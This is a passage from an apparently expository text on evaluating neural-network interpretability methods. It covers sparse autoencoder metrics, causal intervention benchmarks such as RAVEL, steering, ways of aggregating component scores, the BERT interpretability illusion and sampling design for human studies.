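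Labels can also expose gaps in a component that seems to match a concept. To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe on the activations to recognise tokens that start with a given letter, and use sparse probing to find the main component or components for that letter. On tokens that the probe classifies correctly, they check how much of the activation along the probe's direction comes from the main components. If these supply less than all of it, the absorption score is the share that other components supply. For example, if the "starts with S" component contributes 1 on the token "short" and a component for that word contributes 3, the absorption score is 0.75.

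Dead components can distort this measure too. Karvonen and colleagues first reported that SAEs with the original ReLU design had little absorption. After they improved the training, the same design had the most absorption of any design. They now believe a high share of dead components caused the earlier result.

### Lucky matches

When researchers search a large dictionary for the component that best fits a label, some of the fit comes from the size of the search. Suppose five of 100 images show a rare attribute, and each component in a meaningless dictionary fires on five images at random. A given component has about a 0.06 percent chance of firing on at least three of the five images with the attribute, which would give it a precision and a hit rate of at least 60 percent. The chance that a dictionary contains at least one such component is 7 percent with 128 components and 91 percent with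 4,096.

Held-out data corrects for this kind of luck, since a component that hit the right images by accident will not do so on new ones, but it does not correct for directions that happen to be close to the concept. In a space of 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. The best of 128 random directions reaches about 0.11, and the best of 4,096 about 0.16. Because that alignment is real, it would persist on new data even though nothing has been learned. To account for it, researchers have to run the same search on an untrained dictionary of the same size.

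### Matching sets of components to labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) include this correction in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 components on image representations from CLIP and DINOv2. Their labels come from CUB, which has bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes such as the colour of the underparts, and from COCO, which has everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

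Klotz and colleagues treat a component as firing when its score is above zero and calculate F1 between its firings and each label. The simple version matches each label with the component that has the highest F1. This penalizes an SAE that splits "striped belly" into one component for some birds and another for the rest, so they also match labels with small groups of components. They pick the component that best fits the label, remove the images it accounts for, and repeat with the remaining images until F1 stops rising or the group has three members. The group counts as firing when any member fires. To choose members, they use a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision than to hit rate, because other members can make up for a component's misses but can't remove its false alarms.

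The matching score is the average F1 over all labels. An untrained SAE's matching score rose steadily with dictionary size in all four combinations of dataset and image model. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained score at each size. After the subtraction, groups still matched labels better than single components did. On the birds, the corrected score peaked at only 256 components for one SAE design and at 512 for another. On the scenes, it usually kept rising or levelled off. All the SAEs scored well below probes that used the whole image representation, so much of the labelled information was available but not isolated in a small group of components.

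Some low scores come from the labels. For orange upperparts, three of the four highest-scoring images showed birds whose orange plumage was on the underside. The components responded to the colour but not to its position on the body. For a striped breast pattern, at least one image that appeared to show the pattern had the wrong annotation.

### Changing one thing in the image

A component can match a label because it responds to something that usually accompanies the labelled concept. Klotz and colleagues found a component that matched "sports ball", but its top four images were all tennis scenes, one of which had neither a visible ball nor the label. To separate the object from its surroundings, they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled respect. They changed one attribute in the bird pictures, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and removed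 an object from the scenes. After checks by a classifier and people, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained.

The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched components respond to the edit:

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Here Δ_add is the share of pairs in which the components for the added attribute start firing, minus the share in which they stop. Δ_rem is the same difference for the components for the removed attribute, and should be negative. Suppose the "spotted" components start firing in 60 of 100 pairs and stop in 5, while the "plain" components start in 10 and stop in 40. Then Δ_add is 0.55, Δ_rem is −0.30 and the TAPAScore is 0.85. A component that fires on every image contributes nothing, and neither does one that switches on and off at random. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds but 1 for the scenes, where nothing is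 added, so scores from the two sets are not on the same scale.

For one SAE design on the birds, the matching score rose as the dictionary grew to 2,048 components, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Bigger dictionaries had components that matched the labels better but responded less to the edits. Across SAE designs and sizes, the two measures were positively correlated on the birds, which supports Klotz and colleagues' conclusion that they largely agree. On the scenes, however, the correlation was near zero for groups of components and negative for single ones, so a matching score can't replace the edited images.

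The TAPAScore also doesn't penalise components that react to the wrong edits. Klotz and colleagues report separately that when an edit left an attribute alone, the components matched to that attribute still switched on or off in 21 percent of cases for the birds and 12 percent for the scenes. They call this low, but 21 percent is a lot when the attribute did not change. Some of these reactions may come from imperfect pictures, since people in a blind recheck rejected 11 percent of a sample of bird pairs that the classifier had passed.

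### Which scores notice training

Two other scores measure how close each component comes to having a single meaning. The feature monosemanticity score (FMS), from Härle and colleagues, trains a predictor to relate components to labelled attributes. The monosemanticity score (MS), from Pach and colleagues, needs no labels. It averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs on which the component fires more strongly. If a component fires equally on three images, two of gulls with a similarity of 0.9 and one of a lorry with a similarity of 0.2 to each gull, its MS is 0.43. If it fires only on the gulls, its MS is 0.9. MS doesn't penalise a component for failing to fire on relevant images, so one that fires on only those two gulls out of a thousand would also get 0.9.

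Klotz and colleagues compared these scores under three conditions: trained SAEs, an untrained SAE, and random numbers in place of component scores. A score that measures what an SAE has learned should drop in the last two. The matching scores dropped clearly on both datasets, and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero. MS hardly changed on either dataset. FMS hardly changed on the birds but separated the conditions on the scenes. A fifth measure, of how well an SAE preserves which images are neighbours, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

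MS failed on the varied COCO scenes as well as on the bird photographs, so its failure can't be due only to bird photographs resembling one another. The comparison uses averages over all components, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that FMS and MS were not designed to grade whole SAEs, so either score could still be useful for picking out individual components. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a measure that separates trained from untrained SAEs may still rank two trained ones wrongly.

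Editing an image tests what makes a component fire, but testing what the network then does with the component requires changing the component itself.

### Removing components from a classifier's input

Karvonen and colleagues introduced two measures that set components to zero and record the effect on probes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. In one case, they train it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The probe learns gender along with profession, so it makes mistakes on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses. They then find the SAE components that contribute most to a separate gender probe, set them to zero, and test the biased probe again:

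SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

All three accuracies are for predicting profession on the balanced set, and A_best is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If removing the components raises accuracy from 0.62 to 0.78 and A_best is 0.94, SCR is 0.5. The score is low if much of the gender information lies in other components, or if the removed components also carry information about profession.

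Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes and needs no biased data. There is one probe per class, such as accountant, architect or dentist. Researchers remove the components most relevant to one class and measure the loss of accuracy for every probe:

TPP = (mean loss for the class whose components were removed) − (mean loss for the other classes)

If removing the accountant components lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, the score for that class is 0.18. The formula printed in the SAEBench paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would give good isolation a negative score, although high scores are described as good in the text.

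Karvonen and colleagues chose removal because it is a stricter test than increasing a component's activation. A large increase in one component can change behaviour even if the concept is spread over many, but removal works only if researchers have found nearly all of them. The main results remove 20 components. Both measures take little compute because neither runs the rest of the network. This is also their main limitation, because they show only whether a linear probe can still detect a concept in the altered activations, not whether the network's own behaviour changes. A change in TPP also depends partly on how accurate the probes were initially, and SAEs trained on a network with random weights scored higher than those trained on the real one.

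Results on the two measures differed from those of automated interpretability. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 components, automated interpretability scores generally rose, but SCR fell for most SAE designs. Removing a fixed number of components removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary, so Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with between 5 and 500 components removed, and most designs still scored lower at the larger size. They suspect that wide SAEs split concepts into narrow pieces that are easy to describe but hard to collect. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains a series of nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones have to retain broad concepts. It had the best SCR scores in the usual range of L0, although it reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately than several other designs.

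### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* tests the network's own output. Its data cover five kinds of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, each with four to six attributes. The task is to find components that can be changed to alter one attribute, such as a city's country, without altering the entity's other attributes.

Take the country of Paris, and suppose that a method has chosen a set of country components.

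1. Run the language model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the scores of these components at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run it on a prompt that asks for the country of Paris. At the last token of "Paris", replace the scores of the country components with the recorded ones, and leave all other components as they are.
3. Convert the scores back into activations and let the model continue. The answer "Japan" counts as a success.
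4. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". Here the answer should still be "French".

The cause score is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute on which the answer changes to the other entity's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about the remaining attributes on which the original answer survives, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two:

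score = (cause + isolation) / 2

In this example, answering "Japan" and then "Japanese" gets the full score for cause and zero for isolation on language. Replacing Paris's whole activation vector with Tokyo's would be expected to produce both answers. The model, Llama 2 7B, answers about 95 percent of the prompts correctly, so if the two entities never share a value, making no intervention gives an isolation score of about 95, a cause score of 0 and an overall score of about 48.

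The table gives overall scores for entities that were not used to choose the components, then the two separate scores for a city's country. "Neurons" here are the coordinates of the residual stream.

| What is replaced | Overall | Country: cause | Country: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | – | – |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 58.6 | 36.3 |
| SAE components | 48.6 | 70.0 | 40.4 |
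| Neurons, chosen for cause | 52.2 | 70.6 | 44.8 |
| Neurons, chosen for cause and isolation | 53.7 | 73.0 | 58.6 |
| Supervised directions, trained for cause | 56.5 | 83.8 | 30.1 |
| Supervised directions, trained for both | 60.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |

Principal components scored worse than no intervention, and SAE components scored about the same as no intervention. Components with an average near 50 can also behave very differently. Replacing SAE components chosen for country changed the answer 70 percent of the time but disturbed most other attributes. Replacing those chosen for language had little effect on anything, with an isolation score of 91.8 and a cause score of only 5.0.

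The supervised directions come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains them so that replacing the activation along them produces the desired answer, rather than choosing among existing components. The version trained for both cause and isolation also learns to keep other answers unchanged. It scored somewhat lower than DAS on cause but much higher on isolation, and was the only method in the table to score above 80 for isolation on country.

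### How much of the gap lies in the components

The supervised methods were trained on the same kind of intervention used to test them. *RAVEL* chose the principal components and SAE components by training a linear classifier to predict each attribute and keeping the components with enough weight. A component can predict French well without being the one that the network uses to answer "French". The low scores may therefore reflect how the components were chosen as much as the components themselves. The SAE was also an early design, and reconstructing activations from it adds error that the other methods avoid.

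DAS also has a different kind of advantage, because it can use up to 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions, and 512 or more worked best for most attributes. It finds a space of many directions that jointly control an attribute, and no single direction needs to have a readable meaning. Its success shows that the network's activations allow better control than the chosen principal components or SAE components gave, but DAS doesn't provide a more interpretable set of components.

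The isolation score also arguably penalizes correct behaviour. A city in Japan is in Asia and probably has a Japanese-speaking population. If the network infers the continent or language from the country, changing the country ought to change them too, but *RAVEL* counts this as a failure. Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, as were latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. That agreement suggests that the difficulty comes largely from the network, although all the methods look for linear structure or individual coordinates and so could share a limitation. The isolation score of the country directions varied with depth, rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

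Karvonen and colleagues remove part of the selection problem in their version of the test by training a mask over the SAE components. The mask learns from interventions which components to replace, and it is trained for cause and isolation jointly. Scores then generally rose with L0, whereas one would expect them to fall if the sparsest components were also the cleanest. Learned directions combined with a mask reached 0.87, which they treat as a practical ceiling. This version covers only six attributes of cities and laureates, so its scores cannot be compared with those in the table.

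The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests neurons, principal components, SAE components and DAS on a wider range of tasks. Its test of causal-variable localisation starts from a hypothesis about the steps a network takes to solve a task. For adding two-digit numbers, the hypothesis might include a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 35 = 62 requires a carry, while 21 + 34 does not. If a set of components holds the carry variable, replacing their scores in the first sum with those from the second should make the network answer 52. The benchmark score depends on how often the network's answers after such replacements match the hypothesis's predictions.

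DAS did best there too, and SAE components did no better than neurons. Because the benchmark also uses trained masks to select SAE components and neurons, poor selection is a less convincing explanation for the SAE result than it was in *RAVEL*. The result still applies only to the SAEs tested and to variables the researchers specified in advance. An SAE may divide the same computation in a way that doesn't match those variables, and this kind of test doesn't count that as success.

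### Whether a weight component writes what it detects

Components made of weights raise the question of effects more directly, since each one describes an operation. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) splits a weight matrix into components that each have a reading vector, a writing vector and a gate that determines whether the component is active on a given token. An active component measures the input along its reading vector and adds a corresponding amount of its writing vector to the output. People can find a clear theme in the tokens on which the gate opens, yet the component might write something unrelated to that theme.

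Meaning localisation tests for this mismatch. Cao and colleagues train a separate SAE on the output of the weight matrix. On a million new tokens, they use attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of the effect of an intervention, to find the SAE component that each weight component affects most. A language model then compares the texts that activate the two components and gives 3 points for a similar meaning, 2 if it is uncertain and 1 for a different meaning. The score is the average over 200 pairs minus the average for random pairs, which corrects for any tendency of the judge to rate unrelated texts as similar.

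The test is more demanding than an intruder test because it covers what happens after the component fires. Cao and colleagues also report intruder scores. On a matrix in Gemma 2 2B, their components scored 0.62, while those from an earlier method called VPD scored 0.20, which is chance level. Their components also overlapped less than VPD's in the tokens on which they fired. Their training ties each weight component to a component of the activations, so it was sensible to use an independent SAE for the matching test instead of the one built into the method.

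A high matching score is good evidence that a component passes on the kind of information it detects. A low score is harder to interpret, because many useful operations convert one kind of information into another. A component that detects the name of a city and writes its country would have different themes in its input and output, and the judge might give it 1 point even though both are clear. The score also counts only the most affected SAE component, so a weight component that spreads its effect over ten of them is judged on one. To distinguish a useful conversion from a mismatch, researchers would need to describe the input and output separately and check whether a sensible rule connects them.

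### Readable components and steering

The most direct use of a component is steering, in which researchers add a multiple of its writing vector to the activations while a language model generates text. Steering with a component that fires on legal language should ideally make the text read more like legal writing. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three language models. They measured interpretability with SAEBench and steering with AxBench, which uses a language model to judge whether the steered text expresses the intended concept and still reads well.

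Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability scores and their steering performance was about 0.30. This is the share of pairs in which the SAE with the higher interpretability score steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse, with an adjustment for ties. The SAE with the higher score therefore steered better in roughly 65 percent of pairs and worse in 35 percent, so choosing an SAE by its interpretability score is only modestly better than choosing at random.

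Wang and colleagues suspected that many components in each SAE work poorly for steering, so they selected those that most changed the model's confidence about the next token. Steering improved considerably. Among the selected components, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero and was sometimes negative.

The correlation was computed across whole SAEs, so it does not show whether a readable component steers better than an unreadable one from the same dictionary. Noise in either benchmark would also pull the correlation towards zero, and automated interpretability scores have often failed to distinguish between SAE designs, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger than 0.30. But noise alone would not explain why the correlation disappeared after a selection that made steering work better.

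This kind of gap may arise because most interpretability scores depend on when a component fires, and so on its reading vector and the preceding text, while steering depends on its writing vector and how later layers process it. For example, the component for words about reputation that Paulo and colleagues found could be good for steering despite its low detection score.

Conversely, a component can have an accurate description and still do little when researchers change it. The network may not use the information, or may hold a copy at another token or layer. The concept may be split across components that the researchers did not include. The change may also have been too small, or so large that it produced activations that never occur in practice. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the description is wrong or that the information is irrelevant to the network. The cause score of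 5 for the SAE language components in *RAVEL* is compatible with several of these explanations. Replacing larger groups of components, or making the same change at several layers, would help to distinguish them.

How much the gap matters depends on how the component will be used. A component that reliably activates on requests for malware can be used to detect them even if removing it changes nothing, provided that its precision and recall remain high on new text. Using the same component to stop the model from complying requires evidence from interventions, including evidence about which other behaviours change.

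## From single scores to the whole set

Most of the measures described so far give one number per component. To make a claim about a whole decomposition, researchers have to combine hundreds or thousands of these numbers, and how they combine them can determine the result.

### What each summary leaves out

Suppose two decompositions each have 100 components, scored from 0 to 1. In the even set, every component scores 0.70. In the split set, 60 components score 0.90 and 40 score 0.40.

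| Statistic | Even set | Split set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 10th percentile | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Share scoring at least 0.8 | 0% | 60% |
| Share scoring at least 0.6 | 100% | 60% |
| Best score | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The mean does not show the difference between the sets. The median does not show the 40 poor components, and would still be 0.90 if all of them scored zero. The 10th percentile shows the poor components but not the good ones. The share of components above a threshold treats 0.81 and 1.00 alike, and in this example the choice of threshold determines which set looks better. Researchers should therefore fix the threshold before seeing the scores, so that they cannot pick one that favors a particular set. They should preferably base it on a use, such as the lowest precision at which a detector would be worth running. A histogram of all the scores avoids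 most of these problems and takes up little more space than the table.

Colin and colleagues reported medians because their scores did not follow a bell curve. Zimmermann and colleagues reported means with error bars, and warned that the bars show uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of scores across units. Their nine networks had similar means, but units within a single network differed considerably, which the means alone would not show.

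A pattern among model averages may also fail to hold among individual components. Across Colin and colleagues' six models, those with more concentrated heatmaps tended to have higher localisability. Among individual units, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood it. The two studies used different components and tasks, so they don't contradict each other.

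### Weights, dead components and duplicates

A plain average counts every component equally. Researchers can instead weight each component by how often it fires, which measures how much of the firing people can interpret rather than how much of the dictionary. Suppose 990 components each fire on 0.1 percent of inputs and score 0.9, while 10 near-constant components each fire on 90 percent of inputs and score 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.54 because those 10 components account for 90 percent of all firings.

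Weighting by importance measures how much of the network's decision-making people can interpret. Colin and colleagues did something close to this by testing the components that contributed most to each classification. They could choose the same component for several images, so each CLIP component had about three trials on average, compared with 1.3 for ViT-B. If the published medians were taken over trials, CLIP's result depends more on a few components than ViT-B's does. Either kind of weighting can hide a rare component that matters a lot when it fires, such as one for requests about weapons.

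Dead components need a separate scoring rule. If researchers score them as zero, a dictionary that is more than half dead has a median of zero, however good the rest is. If researchers leave them out, training that kills the least interpretable components will raise the average without adding any interpretable ones. Publishing the count at every stage is safer. For example, if a dictionary has 10,000 components, of which 7,000 are live, 6,000 fire often enough to score and 4,200 pass the threshold, readers can calculate the pass rate as 42 percent of all components, 60 percent of live ones or 70 percent of scored ones.

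Counts also help when the sets differ in size. If 70 percent of 512 principal components pass and 40 percent of an SAE's 16,384 components pass, PCA has the higher share but only about 358 passing components, compared with about 6,550 for the SAE. The larger count means little if many of the SAE's components are near copies of one another.

Duplicates can also raise the share of interpretable components. If a set has 50 interpretable and 50 uninterpretable components, replacing each interpretable one with ten copies of itself raises the share from 50 to 91 percent, although the set describes nothing new. Cao and colleagues guard against this by reporting overlap alongside the intruder score. For each pair of components, they divide the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which at least one fires, then average over the pairs. On Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.03 for their method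 and 0.44 for VPD, the earlier method they compared it with. They first removed extremely sparse and extremely dense components, so these figures do not cover the whole dictionary.

A high average overlap is good evidence of redundancy, but a low one doesn't rule it out. If a dictionary of 10,000 components has 1,000 groups of ten identical copies, and different groups never fire together, the average overlap is only 0.0009. Measuring each sampled component's overlap with the most similar other component in the full dictionary would reveal the copies, since every overlap would be 1.

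### Why the best score cannot rank methods

The best score in a set depends on the number of components as well as on their quality. If *n* scores are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected maximum is

E[max] = ∫ *x* · *n* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

where φ is the density of the curve and Φ(*x*) is the share of scores below *x*. For 100 components the result is about 2.5, and for 10,000 it is about 3.9. The typical component scores 0 in both cases. The larger set has a better best component only because it contains more draws.

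This effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. If every component in the set of 100 improved by half a standard deviation, its expected best score would rise to 3.0, still well below the larger set's 3.9. Showing the best ten components instead of the single best does not solve the problem, because their average score would be roughly 1.7 in the smaller set and 3.4 in the larger.

Real scores are neither independent nor exactly bell-shaped, and some, such as accuracy, have an upper limit. Both sets may contain components that reach this limit, in which case their best scores are equal and can't distinguish the methods.

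Measurement error inflates the maximum further. If error accounts for half of the variance in the scores, the component that scored 3.9 should average about 1.95 when researchers retest it on fresh inputs. Retesting corrects for this inflation but not for the difference in set size. Drawing 100 components at random from the larger set and comparing the best component in each group of 100 would correct for size, but it still wouldn't measure how interpretable the typical component is.

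The best score is useful for judging whether a decomposition contains any component good enough for a particular purpose. Someone who needs one detector for malware requests doesn't need the median score. The best score still needs to be tested on new data and compared with the best result from an equally large search through meaningless components, as Klotz and colleagues did with their untrained SAEs.

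### One network out of five

A single outlier can also determine the result of comparing averages. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method (LIB) that starts from principal components, rescales them to equal variance, and rotates them so that each affects as few components as possible in the next layer. LIB also drops directions with almost no effect on that layer.

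In one test, Bushnaq's team used small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks usually solve this task by representing numbers as waves of several frequencies, so researchers know in advance what a clean component should look like. Bushnaq and colleagues counted a component as monosemantic if a single wave explained more than 90 percent of its variance. They trained five networks from different random seeds and examined the ten highest-ranked components in each of three layers, or 30 per network.

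| Seed | LIB | PCA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 | +8 |
| Mean | 14.8 | 13.6 | +1.2 |
| Mean without seed 4 | 15.25 | 15.75 | −0.5 |

LIB has the better mean, but PCA does if seed 4 is excluded. PCA also has the better median over all five seeds (16, against 14 for LIB), although the median of the per-seed differences is zero. The two methods differ on only two of the five networks, and each does better on one of them.

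Leaving out seed 4 tests how much the result depends on one network, and it shows that LIB's lead comes entirely from seed 4. It doesn't show that PCA is better, because PCA's lead without seed 4 comes entirely from seed 0. Leaving out seed 0 instead would increase LIB's lead from 1.2 to 2.0. Researchers who chose which network to drop after seeing the results could therefore support either method.

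The calculation also does not show that seed 4 is an error. PCA may occasionally fail on networks of this kind where LIB does not, which would be an advantage for LIB. One possible cause is a near-tie in variance between waves of two frequencies, since PCA could then mix them almost arbitrarily. Inspecting the components in that network would test this. Researchers could instead train more networks to better estimate how often PCA fails, because one failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 72 percent. They can legitimately drop a network if it breaks a rule they set beforehand, for example that it must have learned to add.

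Bushnaq and colleagues handled the outlier well. They published all five pairs of counts, attributed the apparent advantage to seed 4, and concluded that LIB components are not clearly more monosemantic than principal components. They also said that the network in their main diagram is the simplest of the five, and provided diagrams for the others. SAE scores also vary between training runs, so the same caution applies to them.

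### What a gallery can hide

Many papers support claims about a decomposition by showing components beside their top examples. Researchers select both the components and the examples in such a gallery. If 10 percent of a 10,000-component dictionary is readable, they can fill fifty different galleries of 20 components each with only readable ones. Choosing components at random solves this problem, but the examples may still mislead readers.

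In GPT-2 Small, for example, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the top examples for LIB direction 109 were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, followed by surnames beginning with H. Those at the negative end were mostly "cos" and similar tokens. These patterns did not explain the examples in the middle of the range, so they concluded that the obvious interpretation was probably wrong. They suspect that a few unusual texts in the dataset dominated both ends.

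Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the problem systematically in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model whose outputs include a 768-number vector that researchers often use to represent a whole sentence. The team computed these vectors for about 625,000 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and novels.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that neuron 221's top sentences had a clear theme within each dataset, but the theme was different in each one. In the Quora dataset, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, and the neuron seemed easy to interpret from those alone. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, they described historical events and began with dates. In the novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

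To see how common this was, the researchers annotated groups of ten sentences. Some groups contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction, and the rest random sentences. Two annotators looked at each group, knowing which collection it came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

| Source of the ten sentences | Groups | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
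|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The gap between the first two rows and the third shows that the patterns were mostly real. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so a readable set of top sentences is not evidence that a neuron is special. SAEs with weights frozen at random values can also produce readable examples. The percentages count cases in which both annotators saw some pattern, not necessarily the same one. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. This average probably comes from few neurons, since the published counts include only five to eight neuron groups per collection.

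Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ from one collection to another. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another, even if their shared topic does not become steadily more common along it. Finally, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others, with rates ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

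Outliers made the illusion worse. The 1 percent of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48 percent of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. Removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

The directions still carried some consistent information. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's range into fifths and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. In a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. In all four collections, 1.9 percent of pairs did, compared with almost none expected by chance. The top examples had not revealed these trends, which suggests that researchers should sample from the whole range of scores and from more than one kind of text.

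The study covers dense directions in one model's sentence vectors, so it doesn't establish how often the illusion occurs for SAE components, which fire on far fewer inputs. But an SAE component's top examples from a single collection also don't show whether the same pattern would appear in another collection.

### Confidence and accuracy

People's confidence that they understand a component is also a poor substitute for testing whether they do. In Colin and colleagues' naming task, participants rated their confidence in each description from 1 to 5. They were most confident on average with DINOv2, at 3.68, yet it came last of the six models in localisability and in agreement between descriptions, and second to last in plausibility.

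The differences in confidence were small, with the lowest model at 3.38. Confidence was not always misleading, since ViT-B came second in confidence and first in both localisability and agreement. Colin and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.34 between confidence and plausibility and 0.30 between confidence and agreement. The averages for the six models give correlations of about 0.26 and −0.20, so the published figures probably compare individual components or responses. Confidence seems to be a weak guide to quality at that level, and anyone who used it to choose the most interpretable model would have chosen the wrong one.

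### Turning an impression into a claim that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability research has relied too heavily on impressions of this kind. A striking picture can make people feel that they understand a network even if it misrepresents the network. Researchers looking through pictures can also choose examples that fit their expectations, perhaps without noticing. The paper compares this to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in an inkblot.

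Synthetic images can also mislead. Leavitt and Morcos describe a neuron that responds to images of random noise. An algorithm that searches for the neuron's ideal input might produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noisy images that activate the neuron most strongly.

Their remedy is to make claims that some possible result would contradict. They show how to strengthen one claim in stages:

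- "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague to test.
- "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" can fail in principle. But finding a few such neurons is weak evidence, since some would occur by chance and others might do nothing.
- "Removing selective neurons should lower test accuracy" names an experiment and the result it should give.
- The strongest version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective they are. It then compares this loss with the loss from removing curve-selective directions that combine several neurons.

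The same approach works for a claim about what a component detects. "Neuron 221 has something to do with songs" is compatible with almost any set of sentences. A better claim would be that, in a new pool drawn from all four collections, questions about the meaning of songs score higher than 95 percent of other sentences. Researchers could also predict that no more than one in a hundred random directions would do as well. They could test both predictions without intervening on the network, but confirming them would not establish that the network uses the neuron.

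Leavitt and Morcos prefer claims about causes, but intervening on a model does not by itself make a claim falsifiable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also describes causal methods as closer to their standard, but lists three further requirements for a claim meant to help fix a model's faults: a stable unit to intervene on, effects that researchers can predict, and clear criteria for success. Stability is difficult to achieve with SAE components, since two training runs often share fewer than half of them. A claim about one numbered component therefore applies only to the SAE it came from, unless researchers show that the same component reappears in others.

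Inspecting examples is still a good way to form a hypothesis for a later test, and Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as a necessary starting point. Inspection can also reveal faults in a metric. When Klotz and colleagues examined the images behind some low matching scores, they found mislabeled birds, which no average would have revealed. The examples to inspect for this purpose are those with surprising metric results, plus a few random ones for comparison. Inspection can't estimate how common interpretable components are unless researchers choose the components by a rule and count the failures.

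### A sampling plan

To support a claim about a whole set of components, researchers first list every component that the claim covers. They can then draw at random from the list, as Liu and Han did when they labelled ICA components by hand, or divide it into groups and draw from each. Dividing by layer or firing frequency ensures that small groups are represented, but the average must then weight each group by its share of the list. Suppose a dictionary has 9,000 rare components with a mean score of 0.8 and 1,000 frequent ones with a mean of 0.4. The unweighted average of 100 components from each group would be about 0.60, but the dictionary's mean is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76.

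Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, because most networks in their study have more units in later layers. Their averages therefore give each layer equal weight. This is reasonable for comparing networks, but it doesn't give the average over all units.

Raters should not know which method produced a component, and the set should include random controls. Bolukbasi and colleagues needed random sentences to learn how often people see patterns where there are none. Their annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, which was a weakness because someone who expects Wikipedia sentences to be about history may find history in them. In a comparison of PCA with an SAE, the layout can also reveal the method, for example if only principal components come with examples from a negative end.

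Researchers also need to set their exclusion rules before collecting data, and to report how much they excluded. Zimmermann and colleagues rejected 57,310 responses, more than two fifths of the total, including 10,570 rejected only because the person had taken part before. They kept recruiting until at least 63 people per network had passed their checks, so the networks had similar amounts of data. Strict checks probably raise the scores, because they select attentive people who understand the task. This has little effect on comparisons if the same rules apply to every method, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how well an ordinary user would do.

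Nine networks form 36 pairs, and even if no networks differed, one or two pairs would appear to differ by chance at the usual 5 percent level. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many comparisons. After this correction, most of the differences between networks were not significant for explanations that used photographs.

### More components or more trials

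With a fixed budget, researchers must choose between testing many components a few times and testing a few components many times. Colin and colleagues chose many components because of their pilot on 80 DINOv2 neurons. They used the average over all the data, 0.5555, as a reference, then repeatedly drew smaller samples to see how much the average varied.

| Data used | Standard deviation of the average |
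|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all their data | 0.029 |
| 30 neurons, all their data | 0.014 |
| 60 neurons, all their data | 0.006 |
| All 80 neurons, 1 image, 1 trial | 0.038 |
| All 80 neurons, 1 image, 3 trials | 0.028 |
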